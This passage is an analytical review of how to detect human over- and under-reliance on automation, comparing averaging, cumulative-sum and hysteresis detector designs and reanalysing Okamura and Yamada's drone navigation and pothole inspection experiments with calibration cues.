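The navigation detector works in the opposite order. It averages the operator's behaviour first, then compares the average with the current benchmark. The comparison is misleading whenever the benchmark changes, because the window still contains behaviour that was appropriate under the old one.

An operator might correctly leave the autopilot on in clear weather and take over three seconds into a storm. When the storm begins, the automation share is 1 and the benchmark switches to recommending manual control. The detector reports over-reliance at its next check, at most 0.12 seconds later. The automation share does not fall to 0.5 until six seconds after the operator takes over, so the report lasts nine seconds in all. For the last six, the operator is doing what the benchmark recommends. An operator who took over the instant the weather changed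 would still be falsely reported as over-reliant for about six seconds.

The same lag causes the opposite error when the sky clears. An operator who stops steering as soon as the autopilot resumes still counts as flying manually for about six seconds, so the detector wrongly reports under-reliance.

No one can react within 0.12 seconds, so every operator who had been relying correctly on the autopilot would trigger the report at the start of the storm. The first cue may well be useful as an announcement that conditions had changed, but it would not single out the operators who had failed to notice. To find out whether detecting over-reliance adds anything, an experimenter would have to compare this cue with a plain weather warning.

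A late cue could also do harm, depending on its wording. In the inspection task, the message "This choice might not be a good idea" followed a particular button press, so its meaning was clear. If the same message appeared in flight four seconds after the operator had taken over, it would seem to refer to the takeover, and the operator might hand control back to the worse pilot. A message that names the mode it refers to, as the navigation cue did, reduces this risk.

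A designer could avoid the problem by averaging mismatches instead of behaviour. Each reading would be 1 if the autopilot was in control while the benchmark favoured the operator, and 0 otherwise. At the start of a storm the window would contain only 0s, whatever the operator had been doing before. Operators who kept relying on the autopilot would cross the threshold after K × w seconds (6 seconds here), and those who took over sooner would never see a cue. The two designs give the same result once conditions have stayed the same for a full window.

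Averaging mismatches gives operators a grace period, but an operator who never notices the storm then gets the cue six seconds late instead of immediately. As a compromise, the detector could keep averaging behaviour but show an over-reliance cue only while the autopilot is in control, as the inspection rule requires. In the example above, the cue would then appear at the start of the storm and stop when the operator took over at three seconds. An over-reliant operator who occasionally tapped a key would interrupt the cue for only 1.5 seconds per tap.

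### Averaging over the whole session

A detector could also average all behaviour since the task began, instead of using a fixed window. In a 2022 driving simulator study of 16 operators, researchers measured reliance this way, as the fraction of elapsed time the operator had used the automation. The operators followed a lead car through wind gusts, traffic and pedestrians, and lost points for leaving the lane, keeping the wrong distance or hitting something. They could switch the automation on or off at any time. It controlled only speed in some trials and also kept the lane in others, and each type had a more reliable and a less reliable version.

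By the end of the trials, reliance on the reliable versions averaged 0.77 for speed control and 0.68 for full automation, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for the less reliable versions. But the curves for the reliable and less reliable versions separated only after about 50 seconds. Before that, operators used the less reliable versions slightly more. The researchers suggest that people needed this long to notice how well the automation was performing.

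The measure itself accounts for part of the 50 seconds. When two cumulative curves cross, operators have spent the same total time using each kind of automation. The poor automation was ahead at first, so operators must have been using it less than the good automation for some time before the curves crossed at 50 seconds, though the averages do not show for how long.

The steep rise at the start of all four curves has a similar explanation. An operator who turns the automation on after ten seconds and leaves it on has a cumulative reliance of 0.5 at 20 seconds and 0.8 at 50 seconds, without changing anything in between.

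As an alarm, an expanding window gets worse the longer the task lasts. If an operator has behaved in one way for T seconds and then changes, the delay is:

```
delay = T × (K - p0) / (p1 - K)
```

With K at 0.5, the delay for a complete switch equals T. An operator who abandons the automation after one minute crosses the threshold one minute later, while one who abandons it after ten minutes takes another ten to cross it. Noise falls steadily as evidence accumulates, so the measure summarises a session well, but the growing delay makes it a poor basis for interrupting one.

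The driving study also suggests that one window length may not suit everyone. The best-scoring operators switched the automation on and off more often than the worst-scoring ones in three of the four conditions, and used it for shorter periods each time. A window much longer than these periods would average a skilled operator's deliberate switching into a middling share of time with the automation on, while a shorter window would track each switch. However, the comparison involves only three high scorers and two low scorers, so it justifies no more than checking for individual differences.

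### Giving recent behaviour more weight

In a simple moving average, a reading counts fully for 12 seconds and then not at all. An exponentially weighted average fades old readings gradually. Each new value combines the latest reading, b_t, with the previous average:

```
E_t = a × b_t + (1 - a) × E_(t-1)
```

A larger weight, a, makes the exponential average respond faster but also makes it noisier. For independent readings, the exponential average is as noisy as a simple average of n readings when a equals 2 / (n + 1). To match the drone detector's 100 readings, a must be about 0.02.

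At this setting, a complete switch takes about 35 readings, or 4.2 seconds, to cross 0.5, compared with 6 seconds for the simple average. A change from 0.1 to 0.8 takes about 5.1 seconds instead of 6.9. This speeds up detection without adding noise, and the program stores one number instead of 100 readings.

The exponential average is sometimes slower than the simple average. For a change from 0 to 0.6, it takes about 10.8 seconds, while the simple average takes 10. It slows down as it approaches its new level, and a reading from 12 seconds ago still has about 14% of the weight of the latest one. It is therefore better at catching an operator who suddenly stops flying the drone than one who drifts just past the threshold. A Kalman filter extends the same idea by adjusting the weight according to how uncertain the current estimate is.

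Reweighting the average does not solve the problem of a changing benchmark. If an operator promptly took over in a storm, an exponential average of their behaviour would still indicate over-reliance for about four seconds afterwards, unless the designer averaged the mismatches between behaviour and the benchmark instead.

### Adding up the evidence

Engineers who monitor industrial processes often use a cumulative sum, which adds up evidence of a problem until it reaches a limit. A simple version for reliance could work in blocks of 1.5 seconds:

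1. Start with a sum of 0.
2. Add 0.5 for each block in which the operator over-relies on the autopilot, and subtract 0.5 for each block in which they do not.
3. If the sum falls below 0, reset it to 0.
4. Show a cue when the sum reaches 2.

An operator who over-relies in every block reaches the limit after four blocks, or six seconds. An operator who over-relies in 80% of blocks takes about nine seconds on average. If the operator over-relies in only 30% of blocks, chance runs bring the sum to the limit after about three minutes on average.

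Raising the limit to 3 increases the delay for continuous over-reliance from six to nine seconds, and the average time to a cue for the 30% operator from about three to 17 minutes. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm three more seconds of over-reliance could do.

The sum's advantage over a moving average is that its window adjusts automatically. It covers everything since the sum was last at 0, which may be a few seconds for a blatant case and much longer for a marginal one. Resetting at 0 also prevents a long spell of good behaviour from offsetting a later mistake.

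A designer must also choose whether to add up mismatches or changes in behaviour. A sum of changes would miss an operator who had over-relied on the autopilot from the start, because that operator's behaviour would not have changed. Work on adaptive automation, in which a system shifts tasks between itself and the operator, had a similar problem. In 1995, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built a system that switched a task between manual and automatic according to an index of mental engagement calculated from the operator's brain activity. The system acted on the slope of the index between successive measurements, so it could automate the task when engagement was rising but still low. A later version compared the index with the operator's baseline instead.

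### Separate thresholds for switching the label

Hysteresis uses two thresholds instead of one, so that the label does not keep changing when the automation share hovers around 0.5. The detector might class the operator as relying on the autopilot when the share rises above 0.6 and as flying manually when it falls below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the label stays as it was.

This would work well for an operator who taps a key every three seconds and whose share alternates between 0.48 and 0.52, but a complete switch now takes slightly longer to register, 7.2 seconds instead of 6.

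Hysteresis would help less with an operator who takes control irregularly. If an operator steers half the time and the standard error is 0.18, the measured share of time spent steering would fall outside the band from 0.4 to 0.6 more than half the time. Widening the band to between 0.3 and 0.7 would reduce this to about a quarter, but a complete switch would then take longer to detect, at 8.4 seconds. Hysteresis stops rapid flickering around the threshold, but only a longer window or better evidence reduces the slower wandering of the average.

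Okamura's printed algorithm for navigation has a single threshold and no minimum interval between cues, so it can present a cue at every check. Okamura and Yamada point out that their method does not guarantee that the operator's choices will settle down, and they suggest using control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems, to develop a better algorithm. This is a sensible suggestion because delay is a common cause of instability in such systems. If cues keep arriving several seconds after the behaviour that caused them, an operator who follows each cue may end up switching back and forth.

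### Experiments on window length

Okamura used one window length for each task and did not compare it with others. No published experiment seems to have varied the window length of a reliance detector and measured the effect on detection or performance. The closest evidence comes from research on mental workload.

In 1994, Humphrey and Kramer tested how many seconds of brain recordings a program needs to tell a high workload from a low one. Participants monitored a display and did mental arithmetic, separately and together. The program classified their workload from 1 to 75 seconds of the brain's electrical responses to particular events, and between 1 and 11 seconds were enough to classify 90% of cases correctly. This is the right method for choosing a window, but the numbers do not apply to reliance, because a second of brain recordings contains much more information than a second of reliance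 data recorded as 1s and 0s.

Other researchers varied how long a task stayed manual or automatic before it switched. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) had six pilots carry out tracking, fuel management and monitoring tasks with cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots tracked best with 15-second cycles, and their workload did not differ between cycle lengths. Hadley and colleagues (1998) used the same cycle lengths with nine participants, who also tracked best at 15 seconds but reported a higher workload. Their brain responses just after each switch suggested they were working harder.

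The switches in these experiments were scheduled rather than chosen by the operator, and very few people took part. The results still suggest a drawback of short windows that the delay and noise formulas leave out. If a short window produces many cues and operators follow them, control will switch between the operator and the automation more often, and each switch may take effort even when it improves the flying.

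A designer could run part of the missing experiment without new participants by replaying logged key presses with different windows, as with different holds and thresholds. The most useful records would be those of the 17 people who flew Okamura's course without cues. Replaying them with windows of 6, 12, 24 and 48 seconds would show how often the label changed and how long it lagged behind changes in the weather. A replay could not show whether people fly better with early cues that are often wrong or later cues that are usually right, so researchers would have to test that by assigning different windows to different groups in new flights.

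## Deciding how much reliance would have been right

Whether an automation share of 90% is right depends on how well the automation performs compared with the operator. In Okamura's drone task, the autopilot had a success rate of 0.93 in the first clear period and 0.69 in the storm, while people flying by hand averaged about 0.80 in both. If the success rate of a shared flight is the average of the autopilot's and the operator's rates, weighted by how long each steers, a 90% automation share gives about 0.92 in clear weather, almost as good as leaving the autopilot on throughout. In the storm, the same share gives only 0.70, compared with 0.80 for flying entirely by hand.

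The detector therefore has to combine the operator's behaviour with a benchmark. Okamura and Yamada's two conditions cover the two errors, and the other two combinations are appropriate:

| | P_A is higher than P_H | P_H is higher than P_A |
|---|---|---|
| Operator relies on the automation | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Operator controls manually | Under-reliance | Appropriate manual control |

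The conditions in Okamura's dissertation compare the operator's estimate of P_A with the true P_H, which assumes that people know how well they perform by hand. Okamura cites research supporting this assumption, but *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people taking advice from AI systems, argues that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance. Such illusions do not affect the table, which depends only on what the operator does and which success rate is really higher.

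The table also doesn't account for how much P_A and P_H differ. An operator who relies on an autopilot that succeeds 79% of the time, when they would succeed 80% of the time themselves, gets the same label as one who relies on an autopilot that nearly always fails. A designer could avoid trivial cues by labelling behaviour only when the difference exceeds some minimum.

### Right on average or right each time

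Researchers who study AI advice often judge reliance one decision at a time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under these definitions, an operator who leaves a 93% reliable autopilot on in clear weather over-relies on it whenever it fails. Under Okamura and Yamada's conditions, the same operator is right to leave it on throughout, because nobody could have known in advance when it would fail.

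The case-by-case approach has produced more informative measures than a simple acceptance rate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several that require the person to answer before seeing the advice. One is the switch fraction, how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's when the two differ. But people can switch at the wrong times, so appropriate reliance requires both accepting helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice.

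*Knowing About Knowing* measures these two abilities separately, using only cases in which the person and the AI at first disagree and one of them is right:

```
relative AI reliance   = correct switches to the AI / cases where the AI was right
relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / cases where the person was right
```

Suppose that two people each disagree with an AI 20 times. The AI is right in 12 of these cases and the person in 8. Both people switch 13 times:

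| | Switches when the AI was right | Switches when the person was right | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 9 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Second person | 12 of 12 | 1 of 8 | 65% | 100% | 88% |

Both people have the same switch fraction, although the second makes far better use of the advice. An automation share calculated over a whole flight has the same weakness.

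These formulas do not transfer directly to flying, because the operator never gives a first answer and nobody learns how the autopilot would have performed while the operator was flying, or vice versa. An analyst could still report two figures: the share of time the operator uses the autopilot when the benchmark favours it, and the share of time they fly manually when the benchmark favours them. Scores of, say, 70% and 60% would be more informative than an overall automation share.

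The benchmark could also be too easy to meet, because switching at the right moments can work better than either pilot alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's decisions with the best possible combination of human and AI judgements, and with a baseline that uses only one of them.

Suppose bends make up a third of the drone's course. In the storm, the autopilot succeeds 90% of the time on straight stretches but only 27% of the time in bends, an average of 0.69. The operator succeeds 80% of the time everywhere. The best plan is to use the autopilot on the straights and fly the bends by hand, for a success rate of about 0.87. An operator who follows this plan does better than one who flies by hand throughout, but a detector with one benchmark for the whole storm would report over-reliance on every long straight. A separate benchmark for each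 type of stretch would fix this, but the designer would need to know P_A and P_H for each.

### The benchmark in the navigation study

Okamura's published navigation algorithm estimates P_H and P_A every time it checks the controls. In the experiment, the detector just looked up the weather. For every participant, it assumed that P_A was higher than P_H in clear weather and lower in the storm, so it could report only under-reliance in the clear periods and only over-reliance in the storm.

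Okamura used research on vision to justify this order. He assumed that a real drone would find its position from camera images, which is difficult in poor light, and he cited evidence that people recognise blurred or noisy images better than leading neural networks do. P_A should therefore vary more with the weather than P_H. The simulated autopilot did not use a camera, so Okamura distorted its error measurements instead.

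He then checked the order in a pre-test with 20 people, who flew the same course entirely by hand. Their average success rate barely changed with the weather:

| Period | P_A | Average P_H | Difference | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clear period | 0.93 | 0.79 | Autopilot better by 0.14 | 3.04 |
| Storm | 0.69 | 0.80 | Operator better by 0.11 | 2.31 |
| Second clear period | 0.91 | 0.81 | Autopilot better by 0.10 | 2.19 |

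All three differences were statistically significant, so the pre-test supports the assumed order for the average person. But the margin in the storm is narrow, since the 95% confidence interval for average P_H runs from about 0.70 to 0.90 and P_A was 0.69. The main experiment also used different people, aged 46.6 on average compared with 40.0 in the pre-test, and Okamura did not measure how well each of them flew by hand.

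### Operators who differ from the average

A benchmark based on the average person can be wrong for an individual. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, judging whether reliance is appropriate requires knowing how accurate the individual person is relative to the automation.

The pre-test statistics show how much people varied. For a comparison of this kind, the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of people equals the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. In the first clear period, 3.04 divided by the square root of 20 is 0.68, so the standard deviation is 0.14 / 0.68, or about 0.21. The other periods give almost the same figure. (Okamura's printed effect sizes for the storm and the second clear period, 0.49 and 0.52, seem to have changed places, but this makes little difference.)

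If manual skill is normally distributed with this spread, the benchmark is wrong for between a quarter and a third of people in each period. But a normal distribution fits poorly near the top of the scale because it allows success rates above 100%. The last column of the table uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%, with the same mean and spread.

| Period | Who gets the wrong benchmark | Share of people, normal distribution | Share of people, beta distribution |
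|---|---|---|---|
| First clear period | People who fly better than the autopilot | 25% | 34% |
| Storm | People who fly worse than the autopilot | 30% | 25% |
| Second clear period | People who fly better than the autopilot | 31% | 45% |

Chance probably explains little of the spread. If each five seconds of flight counts as a separate trial, a five-minute period contains 60 trials, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.05. On these estimates, roughly four to seven of the 15 people who flew with cues would have had the wrong benchmark in any given period.

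The detector makes mistakes with such people. In clear weather, it reports under-reliance when an excellent pilot correctly flies by hand, and it reports nothing when the same pilot over-relies on the autopilot. In the storm, it prompts a poor pilot to reconsider when they are correctly relying on the autopilot.

Wrongly taking over in the storm can do more harm than wrongly handing over in clear weather. An excellent pilot who hands over to a 93% autopilot in clear weather loses at most seven percentage points, because success rates can't exceed 100%. If skill is normally distributed, the people who fly worse than the autopilot in the storm succeed about 55% of the time on average when flying by hand. If a cue led them to take over, their success rate would fall by about 14 percentage points.

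Okamura suggests measuring P_H in trial runs, since people often practise with a system before they use it. His own participants first flew a three-kilometre training course, which takes about four and a half minutes at 11 metres per second. Flying all of it by hand would give about 54 five-second trials and a standard error of about 0.05. That would identify most of the people who differ greatly from the average, but not those close to the autopilot's success rate. The practice would also have to include bad weather, because some people may cope with it much worse than others.

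Another approach is to adjust the task until everyone is equally good at it. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to do this with a game in which people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. In the first round, the game changes the speed until each player can sort 80% of the pieces alone. Players then share the work with an automated agent that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and they can change the agent's share whenever they like.

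Goroza and colleagues intend to compare each player's reliance with the agent's capability, but a close match is not necessarily best. If the player and the agent can each handle up to 80% of the pieces, they can sort everything as long as the agent gets between 20% and 80%. A player who gives it 20% relies on it much less than its capability would allow, but loses no points. When people and automation can work at the same time, the benchmark may be a range of acceptable shares instead of a choice between one and the other.

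### Trajectory error as live evidence

The quality of the flight itself could provide a benchmark that changes with the conditions and the operator. Okamura scored whole flights by their average cross-track error, the drone's distance from the centre line, but a program could also average it over a moving window, separately for the autopilot and the operator. With e_i as the error at time step i, two possible measures are:

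```
rolling mean error = (|e_(t-w+1)| + ... + |e_t|) / w
rolling RMS error  = square root of [(e_(t-w+1)² + ... + e_t²) / w]
```

The mean uses absolute distances so that errors to the left and right do not cancel out. The root mean square (RMS) error squares the distances, so an occasional wide swing affects it more. A third measure, closer to a success rate, is the share of readings within 5.2 metres (half the width of the course) of the centre line.

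These measures can favour different pilots. Suppose one pilot is always three metres from the line, while another is on it 90% of the time and seven metres away the other 10%. The steady pilot has a mean and RMS error of 3.0 metres and never leaves the course. The erratic pilot has a mean error of only 0.7 metres and an RMS error of 2.2 metres, but is off the course 10% of the time. A detector based on mean or RMS error would recommend the erratic pilot, while one based on staying on the course would recommend the steady pilot. The designer has to choose the measure that matches the goal. Okamura told participants that more accurate flights would score better, while his benchmark compared success rates.

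A greater obstacle is that the drone's error shows only how well the current pilot, whether operator or autopilot, is flying. Okamura compares the operator's choice to a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees only the payout from the one played. After five minutes on autopilot, a detector has plenty of recent evidence about P_A but none about P_H.

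Operators also choose when to take over, and many of Okamura's participants did so when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. Suppose that the autopilot lets the error grow from one metre to four, and the operator then takes over and brings it back to one:

| | Error at successive readings (metres) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| Operator | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 |

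The two averages are equal, although the autopilot was making the flight worse and the operator was making it better. The detector could instead measure how the error changes while each pilot is in control, but this may overstate how much the operator helped. A large error often shrinks anyway, and the autopilot might have corrected this one without help. Ignoring the first few seconds after each takeover would reduce the bias, but in a task with a 1.5-second hold, it would discard most of the evidence from brief corrections.

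A better comparison would start the operator and the autopilot from the same position. Because the autopilot is a program, the detector could simulate what the autopilot would have done while the operator is flying. Simulating the operator is harder and requires a model of human steering, as in Wang and Zhou's comparison of driver-assistance systems with simulated drivers. The detector could also prompt the operator to fly an easy stretch by hand occasionally, but this would give little information about difficult stretches.

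Collecting enough evidence also takes time. The operator's advantage in the storm was 0.11, and measuring it with a standard error of half that size would take about 124 independent trials from each pilot. At five seconds per trial, that is more than ten minutes each, twice as long as the storm lasted. If the designer already knew P_A, measuring P_H alone would still take about four and a half minutes of manual flying. Recording errors in metres gives more information than counting successes and failures, so it might shorten this considerably. A detector could also start from the average for the weather and adjust it as the operator flies.

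The sensor that measures the error must also be reliable. In Okamura's storm, the autopilot flew badly because its measurements of cross-track error were wrong. A detector using the same measurements would place the drone close to the centre line while it was drifting away, and would continue to recommend the autopilot. The simulator provides the drone's true position, but a real drone would need a second source that does not fail in the same weather, such as a separate positioning system.

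### When success is not the only aim

P_A and P_H treat every success as equally good and every failure as equally bad. Okamura's extension replaces them with expected utilities, in which each possible outcome has a value and counts in proportion to its probability:

```
EU(automation) = P_A × U(automation succeeds) + (1 - P_A) × U(automation fails)
EU(operator)   = P_H × U(operator succeeds)   + (1 - P_H) × U(operator fails)
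```

The benchmark then favours whichever has the higher expected utility. If every success is worth 1 and every failure 0, the two formulas reduce to P_A and P_H, and the benchmark is the same as before.

The utilities of the outcomes can reverse the recommendation. In the storm, the operator succeeds with probability 0.80 and the autopilot with probability 0.69, so the operator is better if all failures are equally bad. Suppose instead that success has a utility of 1, and that the autopilot fails by drifting gently off course, which has a utility of 0, while operators fail by turning too sharply and damaging the drone, which has a utility of −1. The operator's expected utility is then 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is lower than the autopilot's 0.69, so the autopilot becomes the better choice.

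The extension can also include a second task. Okamura gives the example of a driver who wants to send a text message while the car drives itself. Letting the car drive then has four possible outcomes, because the drive and the message can each succeed or fail. Suppose the car drives successfully 90% of the time and the driver 95% of the time. A successful drive is worth 1, and the driver finishes the message 90% of the time, whether or not the drive succeeds. If a failed drive is worth 0, letting the car drive is better when the message is worth more than about 0.06. If a failed drive is worth −9, the message must be worth more than 0.56, over half the value of arriving safely.

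For zones that prohibit automated driving, Okamura suggests setting the utility of every automated outcome to zero. This works only if manual driving has a positive expected utility. With P_H at 0.80 and a utility of −5 for a failed drive, manual driving has an expected utility of −0.2, so the formula would favour automation where it is illegal. A rule that removes automation as an option in these zones would be safer.

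A harder problem is deciding whose values to use. If the detector uses the driver's own values, it will rarely flag texting, because the driver has already decided that the message is worth the risk, though other people on the road may disagree. If it uses the designer's or regulator's values, it can flag texting, but the flagged behaviour no longer shows that the driver has misjudged the car. Okamura presents the extension as a concept that needs further research and testing.

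### What a careful operator could have known

An operator can also miss a problem without doing anything wrong. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection (2000) that calling behaviour complacent means blaming "the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several things to watch cannot watch all of them continuously, so even the best possible pattern of checking will miss some problems. A missed problem therefore does not by itself show that the operator relied too much on the automation. It is fairer to compare how often the operator checked with how often they should have checked.

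A simple model shows why. Suppose that an operator checks the autopilot every T seconds, each check costs k because it takes attention from other work, faults occur at an average rate of r per second, and each second of an unnoticed fault costs c. A fault goes unnoticed for T / 2 seconds on average, so the total cost per second and the best interval are:

```
cost per second = k / T + r × c × T / 2
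best interval   = square root of [2k / (r × c)]
```

If there is one fault every ten minutes, and the penalty is 1 for each second a fault goes unnoticed and 0.03 for each check, the operator should check every six seconds. A drone that starts on the centre line of its course and turns five degrees away leaves the course after about 5.4 seconds, so this operator would notice about one such turn in ten too late, even with instant reactions. Checking more often would catch more of these turns in time but increase the total penalty.

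The right interval between checks depends on how the designer sets up the costs. In this model, an operator should check a more reliable autopilot less often. With one fault every 20 minutes, the best interval rises to about 8.5 seconds. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, but its optimal strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability.

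The researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently overall but became more efficient with time. The lower overall efficiency might suggest complacency, but complacency should have made their monitoring worse with time. An analysis based only on missed problems would not have revealed this pattern.

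Okamura and Yamada's conditions partly answer the objection, because they are based on success rates rather than individual failures. But they use the true P_A and P_H at that moment, which the operator may have had no chance to learn. This matters little when a thunderstorm darkens the screen, but much more when a sensor fails silently, because even an operator who checks at the best possible interval will count as over-reliant until the next check.

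Inagaki and Itoh (2013) account for more of the operator's circumstances in a framework for driver-assistance systems. In it, overtrust concerns how drivers assess the situation, which depends partly on their chances to observe the system. They treat overreliance as a choice of action, and consider the benefits drivers expect and the time they have to intervene. Drivers who use lane keeping every day have many chances to see its limits, but they have none with the automatic emergency brake if they have never needed it. If a fault leaves half a second to react, a driver who does not take over may not have had time to.

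A detector that averages mismatches can allow for some of this through its delay. With a 12-second window and a threshold of 0.5, an operator has six seconds to notice a change before the cue appears, which equals the best checking interval in the example. If the autopilot were more reliable and the best interval were 8.5 seconds, the same detector would sometimes report over-reliance before a careful operator was due to check.

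## Tests on a task of separate inspections

Okamura and Yamada first tested their detector on the pothole inspection task. Participants in an online simulator steered the drone from checkpoint to checkpoint with two cursor keys and clicked "Auto" or "Manual" at each one.

If participants chose Auto, the drone's verdict appeared for three seconds beside a photograph of the road. If they chose Manual, they looked at the photograph and reported whether it contained a pothole. They got no feedback on whether either answer was correct, because a real inspection system would not have that information. Participants who chose Auto could still compare the drone's verdict with the photograph, but those who chose Manual learned nothing about how the drone would have performed. An indicator in the corner of the screen always displayed the reliability of the automatic inspection.

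### Four cues in one storm

For the first experiment, Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people through a crowdsourcing service and randomly assigned each to one of four calibration cues or to no cue. The instructions said that automatic inspection was very reliable, though its reliability could vary with the weather, and that manual inspection succeeded 75% of the time on average. After three practice inspections, participants did six in clear weather, when the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm darkened the screen, and the drone's success rate fell to 50%. People inspecting manually succeeded 81% of the time before the storm and 86% during it.

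The four cues were:

- **Visual:** a red warning triangle, pointing downwards.
- **Audio:** a tone falling from 400 to 250 hertz, based on earlier work by Komatsu and colleagues on sounds that suggest a machine is unsure.
- **Verbal:** a speech balloon suggesting that the choice might not be a good idea.
- **Anthropomorphic:** an animated drone with an unhappy cartoon face.

The tone played once, and the other cues stayed beside the Auto button for two seconds.

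The next table gives the results for the 116 people whose data Okamura and Yamada analysed. The storm figures cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints.

| Group | People | Manual choices, clear weather | Manual choices, storm | Sensitivity d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Visual | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Audio | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
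| Verbal | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Anthropomorphic | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

All four groups with cues did manual inspections significantly more often in the storm than in clear weather, and the group without cues did not. But a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another do not show that the two rises differ. When Okamura and Yamada compared the groups directly in the storm, the verbal group differed significantly from the no-cue and anthropomorphic groups, and no other differences were significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the verbal cue changed behaviour, but only suggestive evidence that the other three cues did.

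Okamura and Yamada suggest that the verbal cue worked best because it was the only cue that mentioned a choice, which pointed participants towards what they could do next. The tone may also have been hard to hear over the thunder and the drone. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment included only one example of each kind of cue. A triangle with the word "choice" under it might have worked as well as the balloon.

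Some participants may also have obeyed the verbal cue without reconsidering how well the drone was performing, because the screen had only two buttons and criticising one amounted to recommending the other. The cue would still have corrected their reliance, but that correction would be weak evidence about their trust.

### Did the inspections improve?

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well someone tells roads with potholes from roads without them:

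```
d′ = z(share of potholes reported) - z(share of sound roads wrongly reported)
```

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Someone who reports 84% of the potholes and wrongly reports 16% of the sound roads has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of about 0. Only a third of the checkpoints had potholes, so a participant who always answered "no pothole" would be right about two-thirds of the time, but this strategy would not raise d′. The drone's d′ was 1.8 in clear weather and 0.1 in the storm.

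In the storm, the verbal group's average d′ was 0.92, significantly higher than the no-cue group's 0.38. These averages are imprecise because six inspections would include only about two potholes, and missing one would halve a participant's detection rate.

Accuracy, the share of correct inspections, did not differ significantly among the five groups, although it was 0.72 with the verbal cue and 0.60 without a cue. Simple arithmetic helps to interpret this result. Manual inspections at these six checkpoints were right about 88% of the time and automatic ones should have been right 50% of the time, so:

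```
expected accuracy = manual share × 0.88 + automatic share × 0.50
```

This gives 0.58 for the no-cue group and 0.74 for the verbal group, both close to the observed figures. The change in choices therefore seems to have improved accuracy about as much as the formula predicts, and the experiment was probably too small to confirm the improvement. By the same formula, participants who inspected everything manually in the storm would have been right about 88% of the time. The verbal cue closed less than half of the gap between that figure and the no-cue group's 60%.

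### How often the detector fired

The detector showed a cue when the latest choice and at least one of the previous two were wrong. The table gives the share of each group that received a cue at successive checkpoints in the storm.

| Group | 9th | 10th | 11th | 12th | 13th | 14th | 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Audio | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
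| Verbal | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Anthropomorphic | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A cue that works should eventually become unnecessary. The verbal cue came closest to this, but most of its decline occurred at the last checkpoint, when the number of people receiving it fell from 11 of 29 to 2. One checkpoint is too little to show that the problem had gone away. The anthropomorphic cue appeared more often at the end than at the beginning. Okamura and Yamada describe the visual and audio cues as declining too, but the audio rate stayed at 0.50 for the last four checkpoints.

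Over these seven checkpoints, the average participant saw the verbal cue 2.3 times and the warning triangle 4.4 times. A cue that people ignore this often is annoying as well as ineffective.

The firing rates also show that wrong choices came in runs. From the tenth checkpoint to the fifteenth, the verbal group chose the automatic inspection 37% of the time and received a cue at about 31% of checkpoints. If everyone had chosen automation independently with probability 37%, the rule would have produced cues at only 22% of checkpoints. Some participants evidently kept relying on the drone while others had largely stopped.

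Wischnewski and colleagues found in their survey that the way researchers measure trust calibration often limits what they can conclude about an intervention. That applies here because the detector's firing rate and the manual-choice rate are based on the same clicks, so a fall in one and a rise in the other are nearly the same finding. Accuracy and d′ are therefore more independent tests of whether the cues helped.

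### The 78 people who dropped out of the analysis

Of the 194 participants, 78 (40%) accidentally steered the drone far from the checkpoints and ran out of time before inspecting 15 checkpoints. Okamura and Yamada analysed only the other 116 participants. People who could not keep the drone near its route may also have used automation differently, so the results may not apply to less skilled operators.

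The losses could also have biased the comparison between groups. If each group began with about 39 people, 75% of the verbal group finished but only 46% of the visual group did. Random assignment can produce groups of different sizes, so some of the difference in how many people finished may have been present from the start.

The cues are unlikely to have caused many of the losses by slowing people down. Okamura and Yamada expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and the flight to the next checkpoint to take 10 seconds. At that pace, someone who did everything manually would reach the fifteenth inspection in about 375 seconds, well within the 510-second limit.

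A worst-case calculation is also reassuring about the verbal cue. It assumes that both groups began with 39 people, that everyone missing from the verbal group would have relied on the drone throughout the storm, and that everyone missing from the no-cue group would have inspected manually throughout. The manual-choice rates would then be about 0.47 in the verbal group and 0.44 in the no-cue group, which would erase the effect but not reverse it. Under any realistic assumption, the verbal group's rate would remain well above the no-cue group's. The comparisons among the other cues are much less secure, because the differences are smaller and more of those participants may be missing.

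### Why people without cues kept relying on the drone

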